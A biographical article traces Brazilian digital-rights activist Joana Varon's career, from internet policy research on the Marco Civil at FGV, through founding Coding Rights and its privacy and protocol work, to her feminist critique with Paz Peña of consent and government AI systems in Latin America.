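# Joana Varon: from Brazilian internet policy research to founding Coding Rights

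## Legal training and internet policy research at FGV, to 2013

Joana Varon is a Brazilian researcher and activist who works on technology and human rights. She founded Coding Rights, a women-run organisation based in Rio de Janeiro that combines research, advocacy, art and software. Before that, she trained in law and did research at Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private Brazilian university and research foundation, while Brazil was preparing one of the world's first laws on the rights of internet users. Her later writing turned to artificial intelligence, especially the automated systems that governments use to make decisions about people. Her career matters to debates on AI governance because she brought to AI the questions she had already asked about internet law, about who gets to shape the rules and whose country sets the standard. *Joana Varon*, Coding Rights' biography of her,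 emphasises bringing Latin American perspectives into the design and use of technology.

Three terms recur in her work. Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy and free expression, as they apply to digital technology. Coding Rights uses "transfeminist" for a feminism that includes trans people and treats gender together with race, class and sexuality. Decolonial work tries to undo the relations of power and knowledge inherited from colonial rule. GISWatch's *Joana Varon* calls her perspectives "decolonial", though some of her own texts use "anti-colonial" instead.

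### Education

Varon studied at FGV's law school in São Paulo and worked early in her career at its other law school, in Rio de Janeiro.

Varon had a degree in international relations from the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, a law degree from Mackenzie University, with specialisation in new technologies and intellectual property, and a master's in Law and Development from FGV's São Paulo law school. These details come from the fullest account of her studies, an author note in Bertoni's *Hacia una Internet libre de censura* (2012), a book on internet regulation from the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, for which she co-wrote a chapter.

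Contributors usually write such notes themselves, and there is little outside confirmation. FAPESP, the research funding agency of the state of São Paulo, lists one completed scholarship and an affiliation with FGV's São Paulo law school under *Joana Varon Ferraz*, the name she used in her early publications. The scholarship may well have paid for the master's, but this is a guess because the record has no project title or dates. None of these sources establishes the years of her three degrees or the subject of her master's thesis.

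IFEX, a network of free-expression organisations, describes Varon as a lawyer with a degree in international relations. The degree matches the author note, but "lawyer" is less certain, since Brazilian law graduates may practise only after passing the bar association's examination. The notes that Bertoni printed list her co-author Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza as an *abogado*, a practising lawyer, and Varon as a graduate in law. Global Voices' *New Book Proposes Open Internet Policies for Latin America* (2012) uses the safer description "legal scholar".

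### The Center for Technology and Society

The Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV) is part of FGV's law school in Rio. According to Tajra and Denicoli's *Internet Regulation in Brazil*, FGV created it in 2002 for interdisciplinary research on the internet and digital technology. In 2009 the centre worked with the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which sets guidelines for the internet in Brazil, to run an observatory that tracked internet bills and policies. The law school, now called FGV Direito Rio, lists a study group at the centre on data protection and AI regulation.

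By January 2012 Varon was a researcher at the centre and coordinated its A2K Brasil project. A2K stands for "access to knowledge", the position that copyright and patent law should leave the public enough room to use and share what others have made. She also represented the Rio law school at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, where she followed one committee on development and another on copyright. The two roles seem to have gone together, since FGV's *Sobre os autores*, a set of author notes in a copyright textbook, lists another A2K Brasil coordinator in the same WIPO post.

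She was at FGV by 2010 or 2011, though it is harder to say when she started. Her undated slide presentation on Brazil's internet bill ends with an FGV email address and the address of the A2K Brasil website. The latest date in the slides is July 2010, and they treat the bill's arrival in Congress, which happened in 2011, as still to come. Bertoni also describes her as an associate researcher at the think tank CEBRAP and at an innovation observatory in the University of São Paulo's Institute of Advanced Studies, whose website hosts the slides.

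### The Marco Civil and the bills it answered

The slides are about the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users, companies and government. The name means roughly "civil framework for the internet", with "civil" as opposed to criminal. In 1999 a deputy had introduced PL 84/99, a bill that would have punished a long list of online acts with prison or fines. Its opponents compared it to AI-5, the 1968 decree with which Brazil's military government suspended civil liberties. Ronaldo Lemos, the founder of CTS-FGV, argued against the bill in a 2007 article that Tajra and Denicoli treat as the origin of the Marco Civil. He argued, partly on economic grounds, that writing criminal rules for the internet before civil ones leaves people unsure what is lawful and so discourages them from building anything new.

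In *Processo de Construção Colaborativa do Marco Civil da Internet*, Varon Ferraz lists fourteen internet bills from 1995 to 2009 and gives a fifteenth, on the liability of blog owners, its own slide. Several created new computer crimes or heavier penalties. Others dealt with identification. One would have made cybercafés keep a register of customers, and another would have required users to register before going online and their data to be kept for two years for criminal investigations. A few, such as the bills on electronic commerce, were harmless. She also describes a bill that used the fight against online paedophilia to criminalise trivial acts and make providers watch their users, although only one of its more than forty provisions dealt with paedophilia. She must mean PL 84/99 or a very similar bill.

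Meanwhile, the courts had no rules to apply. In one of her examples, from the state of Rondônia, a company had obeyed a court order to delete pages and identify the person responsible, but not a further order to prevent similar communities from appearing. The state court never settled whether preventing them was technically possible.

President Lula launched the proposal for a civil law in 2009, at a free software forum in Porto Alegre. The Ministry of Justice then opened an online consultation together with CTS-FGV and CGI.br. It had two phases, nominally of 45 days each. In the first, which began on 29 October 2009, people discussed topics: privacy, free expression, access, safeguards for sites and blogs, network neutrality (the rule that carriers treat all data alike) and government data. Copyright and telecommunications were left for other laws. The ministry turned the results into a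 draft, and in the second phase, from 8 April 2010, people commented on its text. (Tajra and Denicoli put this phase in 2011, which must be a slip, since Varon's slides link to posts about the draft from April 2010.)

Varon's slides list 800 comments in the first phase and 2,300 in all. Tajra and Denicoli report more than 800 followed by another 1,200, about 300 fewer in total, and neither source explains the gap. Many institutions emailed formal opinions instead of using the comment boxes. Varon names nearly forty Brazilian ones, including the Federal Police, telephone companies, broadcasters, consumer groups and the Pirate Party. Her list of foreign submissions includes several from recording-industry bodies, even though copyright was not under discussion.

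The resulting draft would have required providers to treat data traffic equally and freed intermediaries from any duty to monitor what users post. It would also have compromised on privacy by requiring large connection providers to keep connection records for six months, down from two years in the earlier bill.

### Article 20: who decides what comes down

The most important change in the draft was to article 20, which concerns a provider's liability for harm from content that somebody else posted. Varon presents two versions of the article. The first made the provider liable if the offended person notified it and it failed to make the content unavailable within a reasonable time. The second made it liable only if it failed to obey a court order to make the content unavailable.

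Suppose a restaurant owner objects to a bad review. Under the first version, the owner writes to the site, which has to guess whether a judge would find the review unlawful. The site deletes the review because a wrong guess loses it money only if it keeps the review up. Under the second version, the site can wait, and the owner must go to court.

In these years Varon also wrote a chapter in Bertoni on content filtering in Latin America, with Pereira de Souza, Bruno Magrani and Walter Britto of CTS-FGV. It opens with proposals from Venezuela, Mexico and Colombia; the Colombian one would have let providers take down material on a mere allegation of copyright infringement. According to Global Voices, the chapter argues on technical grounds that filters are imprecise, because blocking one item almost always affects others, and that ordinary users seldom learn that a filter has been at work. infojustice,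 a site on intellectual property policy, presented the chapter with the wider argument that one country's internet rules affect expression in others, so developing countries should help set the standards instead of only receiving them.

All this favours the court-order rule, but there are also arguments against it. Judges can overreach. In the chapter's own Brazilian example, a judge ordered the whole of YouTube blocked because of one video of a model on a beach. Under the second version, the person harmed by the content also has to pay for a lawsuit and wait. Alberto Cerda Silva, a Chilean law professor writing in the same book, complained that the immunity US law grants to providers had in practice become impunity, even where the provider knew of the violation, though he disliked removal on demand just as much. At a seminar that FGV's own law school held with the broadcasters' association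 in April 2013, participants defended removal at a user's request, without a lawsuit.

The court-order version became article 19 of the Marco Civil, which *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil* describes as the main Brazilian legislation on platform responsibility. The article had exceptions, notably for intimate images published without consent. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held it partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable for much unlawful content if they leave it up after a complaint, but liability for defamation and other crimes against honour still requires a court order.

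### Her doubt about online consultation

Most of the presentation is favourable to the consultation. Varon notes that the second phase drew 77,000 visits, that press coverage was good at home and abroad, and that other legislative reviews were copying the method. Near the end, she asks whether an online public consultation is the same as democratic and equal participation.

Her evidence comes from a different consultation, on reforming Brazil's copyright law. A group called Transparência HackDay sorted the database of comments into "agree", "agree with reservations" and "disagree". The five most active people wrote 650 comments within 21 hours, 11% of the total, and 627 of them opposed the proposal. One user commented 120 times in two hours.

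If five people wrote 650 comments and these made up 11% of the total, the consultation drew about 5,900 comments. Someone who saw only the count could easily have assumed that more than 600 objections came from 600 people. A comment count therefore reflects persistence as much as opinion, and it favors people who have a free day or are paid to comment.

Five people can tilt the result if the ministry counts comments as votes, but flooding is mostly a nuisance if officials read the comments for their arguments. HackDay could find the pattern because the comments were in a database that outsiders could analyse, whereas a lobbyist's phone call to a minister leaves no such trace. Varon's slides have no comparable breakdown of the 2,300 comments on the Marco Civil, so it's unclear whether a handful of people dominated there too.

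For participation to be truly democratic, she writes, one must also consider digital inclusion, the length and complexity of the legal text, offline mobilisation, and the political strength of those involved. People without a connection, or without the training to read a draft statute, never appear in the database of comments. The ministry partly addressed offline mobilisation by also holding meetings in person around the country. Differences in political strength are the hardest of these problems to fix with a better website. Hoskins (2021), in a doctoral thesis on the making of the Marco Civil, argues that the law failed to confront the greatest concentration of power on the internet, which rests on the commercial exploitation of information. That criticism concerns the law's content more than the consultation, but it points to the same imbalance.

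Varon also wondered whether the collaborative process would give the text enough legitimacy to help it through Congress, where she expected lobbying. Tajra and Denicoli report that by the end of 2012 the bill had come up for a vote in the lower house six times without passing. Network neutrality and the storage of user records were the sticking points in the last attempt. Several parties asked for a public hearing before a vote, even though the bill had been developed collaboratively. The rival criminal bill became law in November 2012, but Congress had removed nearly everything except an instruction to the police to set up specialised units.

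### What her role was

Varon worked at CTS-FGV, which helped to create the Marco Civil, but the sources don't show that she helped draft the law. According to the author notes in Bertoni, Pereira de Souza took part in the project with the Ministry of Justice to draw up the bill. Varon's note, on the next page, lists A2K Brasil, WIPO and her research posts but doesn't mention the Marco Civil. She studied the process closely, explained it to an academic audience and criticised it while it was still under way. She may have done more inside the centre, as junior researchers often do without credit.

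It is also unclear when she left FGV. By the 2014 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, IGF's *Joana Varon* (2014) listed her as founder director of Coding Rights and did not mention FGV.

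## Founding Coding Rights and its work on privacy and surveillance, 2013 to 2018

Between her research at FGV and running an organisation with staff, Varon worked as a consultant. According to her entry for Coding Rights in the 2014 IGF programme, she was studying consumers' privacy rights in Brazil, Germany and China for Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups. She also covered internet governance from the perspective of emerging economies for Global Partners Digital, which works on internet policy and human rights. re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, introduced her in 2015 as director of Coding Rights and listed a third client, the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio), for which she worked on surveillance and digital security.

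The consultancies resembled her earlier work at FGV, but she had also begun making things for people who don't read policy papers. By 2014 she had co-created three websites that mixed law, art and technology, including antivigilancia.org ("anti-surveillance"), and had joined Deep Lab, a collective of women hackers.

In an interview for VICE's *Your Menstrual App Is Probably Selling Data About Your Body*, Varon said the feminist side of her work began with the digital security training she started giving after WikiLeaks emerged. Most people at the open sessions were women. She found it easier to start the conversation with them because feminists already talked about safe spaces and consent, which data protection also depends on. She wanted to create a space for women to work on these questions together.

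### When Coding Rights began

Coding Rights gave 2015 as its founding year in a letter to Brazil's Senate (Coding Rights, 2022). LACNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean, gave the same year when it interviewed the group. But Varon was already using the title of founder director at the Internet Governance Forum in 2014, so VICE's date of 2016 must be too late.

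No launch statement or dated registration seems to be available, but the legal entity behind Coding Rights probably dates from early 2010, years before the earliest known use of the name. Its company number in the Senate letter is 11.758.057. Brazil's tax authority issues these numbers roughly in order, and two unrelated firms with nearby numbers, *AESP* (11.712.388) and *Oliveira & Luz Ltda* (11.767.044), opened on 13 January and 30 March 2010. Devex's directory of development organisations has an entry titled *Coding Rights (Fresas Projetos Educacionais)*, which gives what looks like an older company name, meaning roughly "Fresas Educational Projects". I think Coding Rights took over a small existing company, though two neighbouring numbers are slim evidence.

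Varon probably used the name Coding Rights for her own work in 2014, before a group formed around it in 2015. In March 2015, *Proposal for research on human rights protocol considerations* (Doria, ten Oever and Varon, 2015) listed affiliations for the other two authors but none for Varon. By July, *Human Rights Protocol Considerations Methodology* (Varon and Cath, 2015) listed her under Coding Rights.

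Sources also differ on who founded Coding Rights. LACNIC names only Varon. Refinery29 (2017) calls Varon and Natasha Felizi two of the founders, and The Communication Initiative's *Coding Rights*, a late-2017 profile, describes the group as a collective of Latin American women and coders who came together. Felizi co-wrote two of the best-known early projects, so crediting Varon alone may understate Felizi's part.

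The organisation stayed small. IFEX counted six full-time employees in about 2018, plus others who joined for particular projects. Information on its early funding is sparse, but the Communication Initiative names Canada's International Development Research Centre as a funder. The largest grant on record came after this period. The Ford Foundation's *Coding Rights Educational Projects S/S Ltd* lists $200,000 approved in June 2019 and another $100,000 in July 2021. The "S/S Ltd" in the grantee's name indicates a type of company, whereas Brazilian non-profits are usually associations or foundations.

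### Research, translation, code

Varon told IFEX that the group works in three steps. It first studies a technology and its effects on human rights. Then it translates the findings so that other movements, such as environmental or women's groups, can see that digital issues affect them too. Finally, it thinks about what code it would like to create, based on values other than those in existing technology. She said the internet grew from the principle of connectivity, which she considers important but wants to combine with privacy and data protection.

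Varon told IFEX that from the beginning Coding Rights avoided the eyes and cameras that usually illustrate digital security, because it wanted something people would connect with personally. Its main project of these years was Chupadados, a data-sucking monster named after the chupacabra, which sucks the blood of farm animals in Latin American legend. The project's website collected stories about everyday surveillance, including transport cards in Rio, surveillance balloons, dating apps and childcare apps. In one experiment, a friend of Varon's recorded the advertisements that Facebook showed her during pregnancy. She had previously seen some about politics and technology, but once she was pregnant she saw only advertisements about pregnancy and motherhood, even before she had told her family.

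### What menstruation apps did with data

The best-documented Chupadados investigation is *MENSTRUAPPS*, by Felizi and Varon. It is undated, but the events it mentions place it in the second half of 2016. They searched for apps using four terms, such as "fertility" and "menstrual calendar", and got 1,116 results, or 225 after removing duplicates. From these they chose apps that were among the most downloaded or that the press and people around them often mentioned. They read the terms of use and privacy policies, looked at how each company advertised itself and made money, and described four apps in detail.

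Glow, which had about 3 million users, alarmed them most. Its policy allowed the company to share users' information with third parties, anonymizing it only in some cases. Glow kept users' content even after they stopped using the service. It came from an incubator whose stated aim was to explore "data as a commodity" and which had also produced the lending company Affirm. Consumer Reports had found a flaw in Glow that let almost anyone who knew a user's email address see her data.

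Clue, a German app with around 5 million downloads, did much better. People could use it without an account, and their data then stayed on their phones. If they opened an account, Clue encrypted their personal details and stored them separately from their cycle data. It shared anonymous data with universities for research.

The other two apps were vaguer about what they did. MyCalendar, from Hong Kong, had more than 50 million downloads and a short, generic privacy policy. The company said it had no access to personal data, but the app asked for the email address linked to the user's app store login. Maya, from India, required an account and access to the phone's location and calendar, but had no privacy policy of its own, only its developer's general terms.

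Felizi and Varon concluded that all the apps depended on data financially. This is convincing for Glow but weaker for Clue, which carried no advertisements and relied on venture capital, including $10 million in 2015. Its investors presumably expected the data to become valuable, but that is a guess about the future. The method is also limited because a privacy policy shows what a company allows itself to do, but not how often it does it, and Felizi and Varon report no tests of what the apps transmitted. VICE's headline about apps "selling" data went further than the study, in which Felizi and Varon wrote that Glow profited from what the data revealed without selling the data itself.

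Besides privacy, Felizi and Varon objected that most of the apps assumed a woman tracks her cycle either to become pregnant or to avoid it, which leaves out many lesbian and trans users. They also compared filling in the apps to the unpaid housework and care that economies have long taken from women. The comparison is a bit strained, because a user also gets something back, such as a prediction of her next period. Clue's chief executive also defended collecting the data on the grounds that it would advance research on women's health. Felizi and Varon responded by asking whether what users learned about themselves was really freeing or just repeated old stereotypes.

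Felizi and Varon's argument about consent is stronger, because someone who must either accept all the terms or do without the app has little choice. They wrote that consent needs information and equal power between the parties, and that companies settle for the absence of resistance. Varon later developed the idea with Paz Peña.

The study recommended using apps that work without an account and blocking access to data that an app didn't need. It also reached the general press when Brasil de Fato's *É seguro utilizar aplicativos de monitoramento de ciclo menstrual* (2017) quoted Varon on how much information such apps request. The third step of the method, building something better, remained a question in a postscript about what a secure app that did not assume heterosexuality would look like.

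### Safer Nudes and Radar Legislativo

Safer Nudes gives security advice to people who send intimate photographs. Varon told Refinery29 that existing guides usually began with "do not share nudes", which she found patronising and useless to people who were already sharing them. She and Felizi had also noticed a US survey in which 10% of women under 30 said someone had threatened to post photographs of them online.

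The result was a folded zine. *Safer Nudes* credits Felizi, Varon and Sosa alongside the artist Galatea La Llorona. Coding Rights' *Safer nudes!* (2016) dates the zine to 2016. Web We Want, a campaign whose advisory board included Varon, dates a "Sensual Guide to Digital Security" by Coding Rights to 2015. The guide was probably an earlier version of the zine.

Varon and Felizi advised leaving out the face, tattoos and birthmarks, and removing the metadata, the hidden details in an image file about when, where and with what device someone took it. They also recommended encrypted messaging apps that delete pictures after delivery and block screenshots. Making the person in the picture unidentifiable matters most, because it reduces the harm wherever the picture ends up. Encryption keeps strangers from intercepting a picture, but in revenge porn the person who spreads it is often the intended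 recipient, who can photograph the screen with a second phone. Coding Rights now warns that the zine's advice on apps needs updating.

Others adapted the guide. Aumarh and Xeenarh, in *Safer Nudes Nigeria*, rewrote it for Nigerian readers with input from local organisations.

Radar Legislativo is closer to Varon's work at FGV, where she had listed internet bills by hand. The website followed bills in Brazil's Congress on privacy, free expression, access to information, gender and innovation, and sent alerts when one changed. According to The Communication Initiative, other human rights movements could customise it to follow the bills that concerned them. IFEX cites it as an example of the third step. The software is useful to a small group that can't read every amendment. It is less clear that an alert system embodies "a different set of values", except perhaps in whom it warns, since companies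 can already pay lobbyists to watch Congress.

### Human rights in internet protocols

Varon was also trying to influence the engineers who write protocols, the shared rules computers use to exchange data. Many protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that publishes voluntary standards. A sister body, the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), does longer-term research.

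According to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), the idea for a group on human rights came up at its boat party on the Bosphorus during the 2014 IGF in Istanbul. Varon was talking with Avri Doria and Niels ten Oever of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation. *Human Rights and Internet Protocols*, which Doria had already written with Liddicoat, compared the principles in early internet documents with those of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Doria and colleagues issued their first proposal on 27 October 2014, and engineers debated it soon afterwards at an IETF meeting in Hawaii.

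The proposal built on existing IETF guidelines that help designers think about privacy when they write a protocol. The three authors wanted something similar for other rights, starting with freedom of expression and association. For example, if a protocol sends the name of the website a person is visiting in readable form, anyone who runs the network can block only that site or record who visited it. A designer who had thought about free expression would at least ask whether the name has to be readable.

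Varon then led the work on method. Her July 2015 draft with Corinne Cath of the Oxford Internet Institute grew into a five-author version, *Human Rights Protocol Considerations Methodology* (Varon, ten Oever and colleagues, 2016), which set out steps for matching engineering concepts to the rights they may affect. In *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations*, ten Oever and Cath (2016) incorporated her draft into a longer text. They published this in October 2017 as RFC 8280, *Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017). RFCs are the numbered documents in which the internet's technical bodies publish standards and research. Varon is not one of RFC 8280's two authors, though its chapter on methodology is presumably based partly on her draft.

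The group was a research group of the IRTF, as the March 2015 proposal had intended, although her Coding Rights biography calls it an IETF working group. The slip is understandable, because the first debate took place at an IETF meeting. But IETF working groups write standards, whereas RFC 8280 is "informational" and binds nobody. The group's later draft, *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2020), became RFC 9620.

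One reason engineers might object is the belief that protocols have nothing to do with rights. On this view, a protocol moves data, and the censor is to blame for censorship. In *Human Rights at the IETF*, Varon and ten Oever (2015) reported the group's contrary position that some standards can enable or threaten human rights. The privacy guidelines support this position, since the IETF had already accepted that a protocol's design can expose its users. The IETF also declared in its 2004 mission statement that neither it nor the internet is value-neutral.

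An engineer can accept all that and still doubt that engineers are the right people to act on it, because rights can conflict. Anonymity protects dissidents, but it also protects men who harass women online, a problem Coding Rights worked on. Courts and parliaments, unlike a mailing list of engineers, have procedures for weighing such conflicts. The best reply is that a designer who ignores the conflict still settles it, without noticing. The group also had no power to make designers consider rights and could only ask them to. That answers the worry about overreach, but it raises the concern that the group's advice may change very little.

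In *The technology we choose to create*, Cath (2021) studied these efforts through 65 interviews and two years of ethnography. Cath knew the group as an insider, having written with both Varon and ten Oever.

The group also tried to persuade engineers with a film, *Net of Rights*, which runs for about 17 minutes and draws on interviews about views within the IETF. It premiered at an IETF meeting, just before the plenary. The invitation came from ten Oever and Jari Arkko, then the IETF's chair, and Eggert forwarded it to the IRTF's announcement list. The organisers had clearly got a hearing, though Arkko's signature doesn't show that the IETF agreed with the film. ARTICLE 19 and Coding Rights launched the film publicly on 4 March 2016, according to ARTICLE 19's *A Net of Rights?*.

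### The FRIDA award and the Mozilla fellowship

In 2017 Coding Rights won the first Award for Women in Technology from FRIDA, a regional fund for digital innovation in Latin America and the Caribbean. The jurors praised its efforts to bring gender into the debate on digital rights. FRIDA's *Coding Rights* (2017) names three projects behind the award: Chupadados, Safer Nudes and the platform for tracking bills. Danae Tapia, who spoke for the group, told LACNIC that the work was often exhausting and that team members had suffered harassment merely for raising the issue of gender inequality. She said that recognition from peers made them feel they were on the right track.

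On 13 September 2017 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, announced a ten-month fellowship for Varon herself. She was one of 15 fellows (Mozilla, 2017). Eleven went to work with organisations such as Human Rights Watch, two were scientists, and Varon and one other were media fellows, whom Mozilla supported in partnership with the Open Society Foundation. The other media fellow was Hang Do Thi Duc, an artist who had made a browser extension that shows people what their Facebook use reveals about them. Media fellows were to explain to the public the most urgent problems facing the open internet, which was much the same as the second step of Varon's method.

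VICE credits the fellowship with helping Coding Rights move on to bigger projects, including Chupadados. The fellowship can't have funded the start of Chupadados, because the menstruation study dates from 2016 and FRIDA had honoured the site before Mozilla's announcement. It may have helped with the English version, which appeared in late 2017.

The new work from the fellowship months was Safer Sisters, a series of short animated images with security tips for women and non-binary people. Coding Rights' *Safersisters* presents it as a way to improve people's phone habits. By May 2018 the campaign was under way, with a new image planned for every Monday. No source states outright that Mozilla paid for it. Varon told IFEX that she loved it when people read an entire security guide but knew most would not, so the group also offered tips that take a single click.

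## Harvard affiliations and the work on AI with Paz Peña, 2019 to 2023

Varon's Mozilla fellowship ended around mid-2018, and in the next academic year she began the first of the two Harvard affiliations listed in most of her later biographies. Over the following years, her focus shifted from privacy to AI. She wrote most of her work on AI with Paz Peña, an independent researcher in Santiago, Chile.

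### Two Harvard affiliations

Varon was an affiliate, not a fellow, of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which brings together researchers and activists who work on digital technology. Her name is missing from the community the center announced for 2017–2018, but it appears among the affiliates in the center's review of 2018–2019. The center named her as a returning affiliate for 2019–2020 (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) and again for 2020–2021.

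Fellows mostly worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, while affiliates could take part from anywhere. According to the Berkman Klein Center, senior staff and faculty directors invite affiliates, and nobody can apply. Affiliates' involvement varies, so the title doesn't show how much time Varon spent on the role. The affiliation connected her, at least formally, with people who matter to her later work. Sasha Costanza-Chock, with whom she made a card game about technology, was a faculty associate. Paola Ricaurte, whose writing on data and colonialism she cites, was a fellow in 2018–2019.

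The Carr Center for Human Rights Policy is part of the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government. Its technology fellowship had more specific duties, set out in the advertisement for its first year, *Tech and Human Rights Fellowship (2019)* (2018). The post was unpaid, lasted a year and did not require living near Harvard. Fellows had to do a research project, come to Cambridge once a semester and join periodic video calls. The centre promised to publish the papers they wrote.

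Varon was not among the 15 fellows the Carr Center named for 2019, the first cohort. But she listed the center as one of her affiliations in an article published in December 2021, so she probably joined a later cohort, in 2020 or 2021. Her project was most likely on governments' use of AI, since the center published a paper of hers on that subject in 2022.

Biographies differ on whether Varon is still a Carr fellow. The one for a June 2026 event, *Reenchantment Technologies* (Varon, 2026), describes the fellowship as current, whereas the one from Coding Rights describes it as past. Coding Rights is more likely to be right, because the event biography was probably reused from an older text. Its wording is almost the same as that of GISWatch's undated biography, and it uses the old name of what is now the Carr-Ryan Center. Both the event biography and the one from Coding Rights still describe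 her as affiliated with Berkman Klein.

### From sexual consent to data

The earliest joint work that Varon and Peña cite in their 2021 article is *Consent to our Data Bodies* (Peña and Varon, 2019), published on 8 March 2019, International Women's Day. The study applied feminist writing on sexual consent to data protection. Coding Rights produced it with support from Privacy International, a British campaign group. In *The ability to say NO on the Internet*, Peña and Varon pointed out that the #MeToo movement and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the political use of Facebook data, had both prompted debate about consent, but hardly anyone connected the two debates. They offered the study as "a critical provocation" rather than a recipe, a description quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ability to Say NO On the Internet* (2019).

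Varon and Peña published the full argument two years later in *Artificial intelligence and consent* (2021), part of a special issue of *Internet Policy Review* on feminist data protection. The paper begins with the idea that consent makes permissible something that would otherwise be wrong, such as sex, taking a loan or using someone's personal data. Law usually treats consent as the act of a free and rational individual. Feminists have long objected that this leaves out the circumstances in which people say yes or no.

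Much of the article's account of those circumstances comes from Y. Pérez, who wrote about sexual consent in a Mexican sociology journal. Pérez observes that a woman's "no" often has no effect on a man who harasses her, and concludes that the possibility of consenting or refusing matters more than the answer. The actor Brit Marling made a similar point about Hollywood, where a woman who refused a powerful producer could lose her livelihood. The French philosopher Geneviève Fraisse distinguishes consent a person chooses from consent a person endures. The journalist Melissa Gira Grant argues that a yes or no is too crude, because consent also depends on the place, the moment and the trust between people. Her example is sex workers, who may consent for good reasons to things they do not desire.

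Varon and Peña's discussion implies three conditions for consent, though they don't set them out as a checklist. A person must be able to refuse without ruinous consequences, must agree to something specific in a particular situation, and must be able to change their mind later. Fraisse and others add that consent is partly collective. The feminist writer Sara Ahmed suggests that people in a secure position may have a duty to say no on behalf of those who can't safely do so.

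Clicking "I agree" fails most of these conditions. Felizi and Varon had already objected to the all-or-nothing choice in their study of menstruation apps, and the terms are also too long for anyone to read every time. Some services don't even require a click. Varon and Peña began asking about this when a friend's Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, connected to a new lamp without her setting it up. Amazon's privacy notice treated use of its services as consent.

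AI adds a further problem because a company can't explain uses of data that it hasn't thought of yet. It may also be unable to predict what a machine-learning system will infer from the data, and it has a commercial reason not to limit future uses. Facial recognition cameras collect data from people who never see a screen where they could refuse.

### A form for families in Chile

The consequences are worse when the other party is a government that distributes benefits, because a family that needs state support can't go elsewhere, as a customer who dislikes a shop's terms often can. Varon and Peña take the term "digital welfare state" from Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, who used it in 2019 for social protection that increasingly relies on data to identify, monitor and punish people.

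One of their cases is Alerta Niñez ("childhood alert"), a Chilean system that uses data about children and adolescents to estimate whose rights are at risk. The data comes from other government databases and from surveys by officials, who must keep it confidential. Poor families have to sign a letter of acceptance to receive the programme's benefits, but they get no clear information about what the state will do with the data.

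A family may refuse, and the government's guidelines include a sample refusal letter, in which the family declares that it has decided "in full knowledge of the potential benefits of this service". Varon and Peña see this declaration as deliberate pressure to stay in. Their view is understandable, because a parent who signs the letter puts on record that they turned down help for a child, with the same state that is assessing whether the child is at risk. The acceptance letter looks the same whether the parent welcomed the programme or was afraid to refuse it.

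It is less clear what a family would lose by refusing, or what refusing would achieve. If the family lost only this programme's help, the pressure was weaker than in Varon and Peña's Colombian example, SISBÉN, a scoring system for social benefits. There, people could lose their benefits if they did not let the state share their data with other databases. And if Chile could go on scoring a child from records it already held, refusing would have achieved very little. Varon and Peña settle neither question in the article. Their evidence about the letters comes from official guidelines, which set out the terms but can't show how families understood them. They cite a complaint that few researchers have studied how marginalised people in poorer countries think about privacy.

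Chilean children's rights organisations had a different objection, which better consent would not address. They said the system imposed one cultural norm on a diverse country and encouraged stigma against indigenous people, migrants and the poor.

### Would better rules be enough?

Many critics of "I agree" want to repair notice and consent rather than abandon it. They propose shorter notices, separate choices for separate uses, and collection only from people who opt in. These reforms could do a lot for the owner of a voice assistant, who can live without one. They would help the Chilean family much less, because the family would still have to sign the form to get help, even if it were clear and had a box for each use of the data.

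A data protection lawyer might answer that a welfare office shouldn't ask for consent at all. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and another is the public interest. Brazil's law is similar. According to the GDPR's preamble, organizations shouldn't rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if they are public authorities. On this view, Varon and Peña are right that the consent is worthless, but the state already has a remedy, which is to drop the consent form and show that it needs the data.

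This is a serious reply, because no office can pay a benefit to poor households without finding out which households are poor. If people's inability to refuse made a system illegitimate, every income test would be illegitimate too. But that inability does mean a signature can't justify the system, so the government needs some other justification.

Varon and Peña question appeals to the "public interest." They ask whose interest a system serves if it automates old inequalities, and they object that governments decide what the public interest is without involving the people affected. They would first ask whether anyone should build the system at all. They do not reject technology in welfare altogether, and they quote with approval Alston's suggestion that governments use it to raise poor people's standard of living instead of obsessing about fraud and savings.

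Varon and Peña propose collective consent, modelled on the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which forbids relocating indigenous peoples without their "free, prior and informed consent". They ask why a similar rule could not apply to data and AI, with consultation from the beginning and consent that the group can withdraw. They acknowledge in a footnote that critics of this model ask why one side should only get to consent to plans that the other side has made.

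The proposal needs more detail than they give it. An indigenous people may have its own institutions for answering a government, but families who qualify for the same benefit usually do not. Somebody would have to decide who speaks for them, and what happens to a parent who wants the service after the group has refused it. Ahmed's duty to say no on behalf of others has the same difficulty, since those in a secure position may misjudge what the others want. Still, a government could consult organisations of claimants before buying a system, even if these problems have not all been solved.

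*Practicing Feminist Principles*, from the Indian research organisation the Centre for Internet and Society, reaches a similar conclusion about consent rules. It holds that letting users easily opt in and out does not make a system feminist if the system is designed to exclude people.

### Not My A.I.

In the Coding Rights project Not My A.I., Varon and Peña extended the argument from consent to automated decision systems themselves, questioning governments' use of them from a feminist standpoint. By the end of 2021 they were using the project's website to map AI systems that Latin American governments were introducing and that might affect gender equality. They looked at gender together with race, class, sexuality and where people live.

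One of its case studies is about a system that Microsoft developed with the local government of Salta, in northern Argentina, to predict teenage pregnancy and school dropout. The provincial governor said in 2018 that, from a girl's name and address, the system could predict five or six years ahead that she was "86% predestined" to become pregnant as a teenager. Critics found statistical errors and said the data was unsuitable for such predictions. Even if the percentage were right, 14 of every 100 girls the state flagged with that score would not become pregnant.

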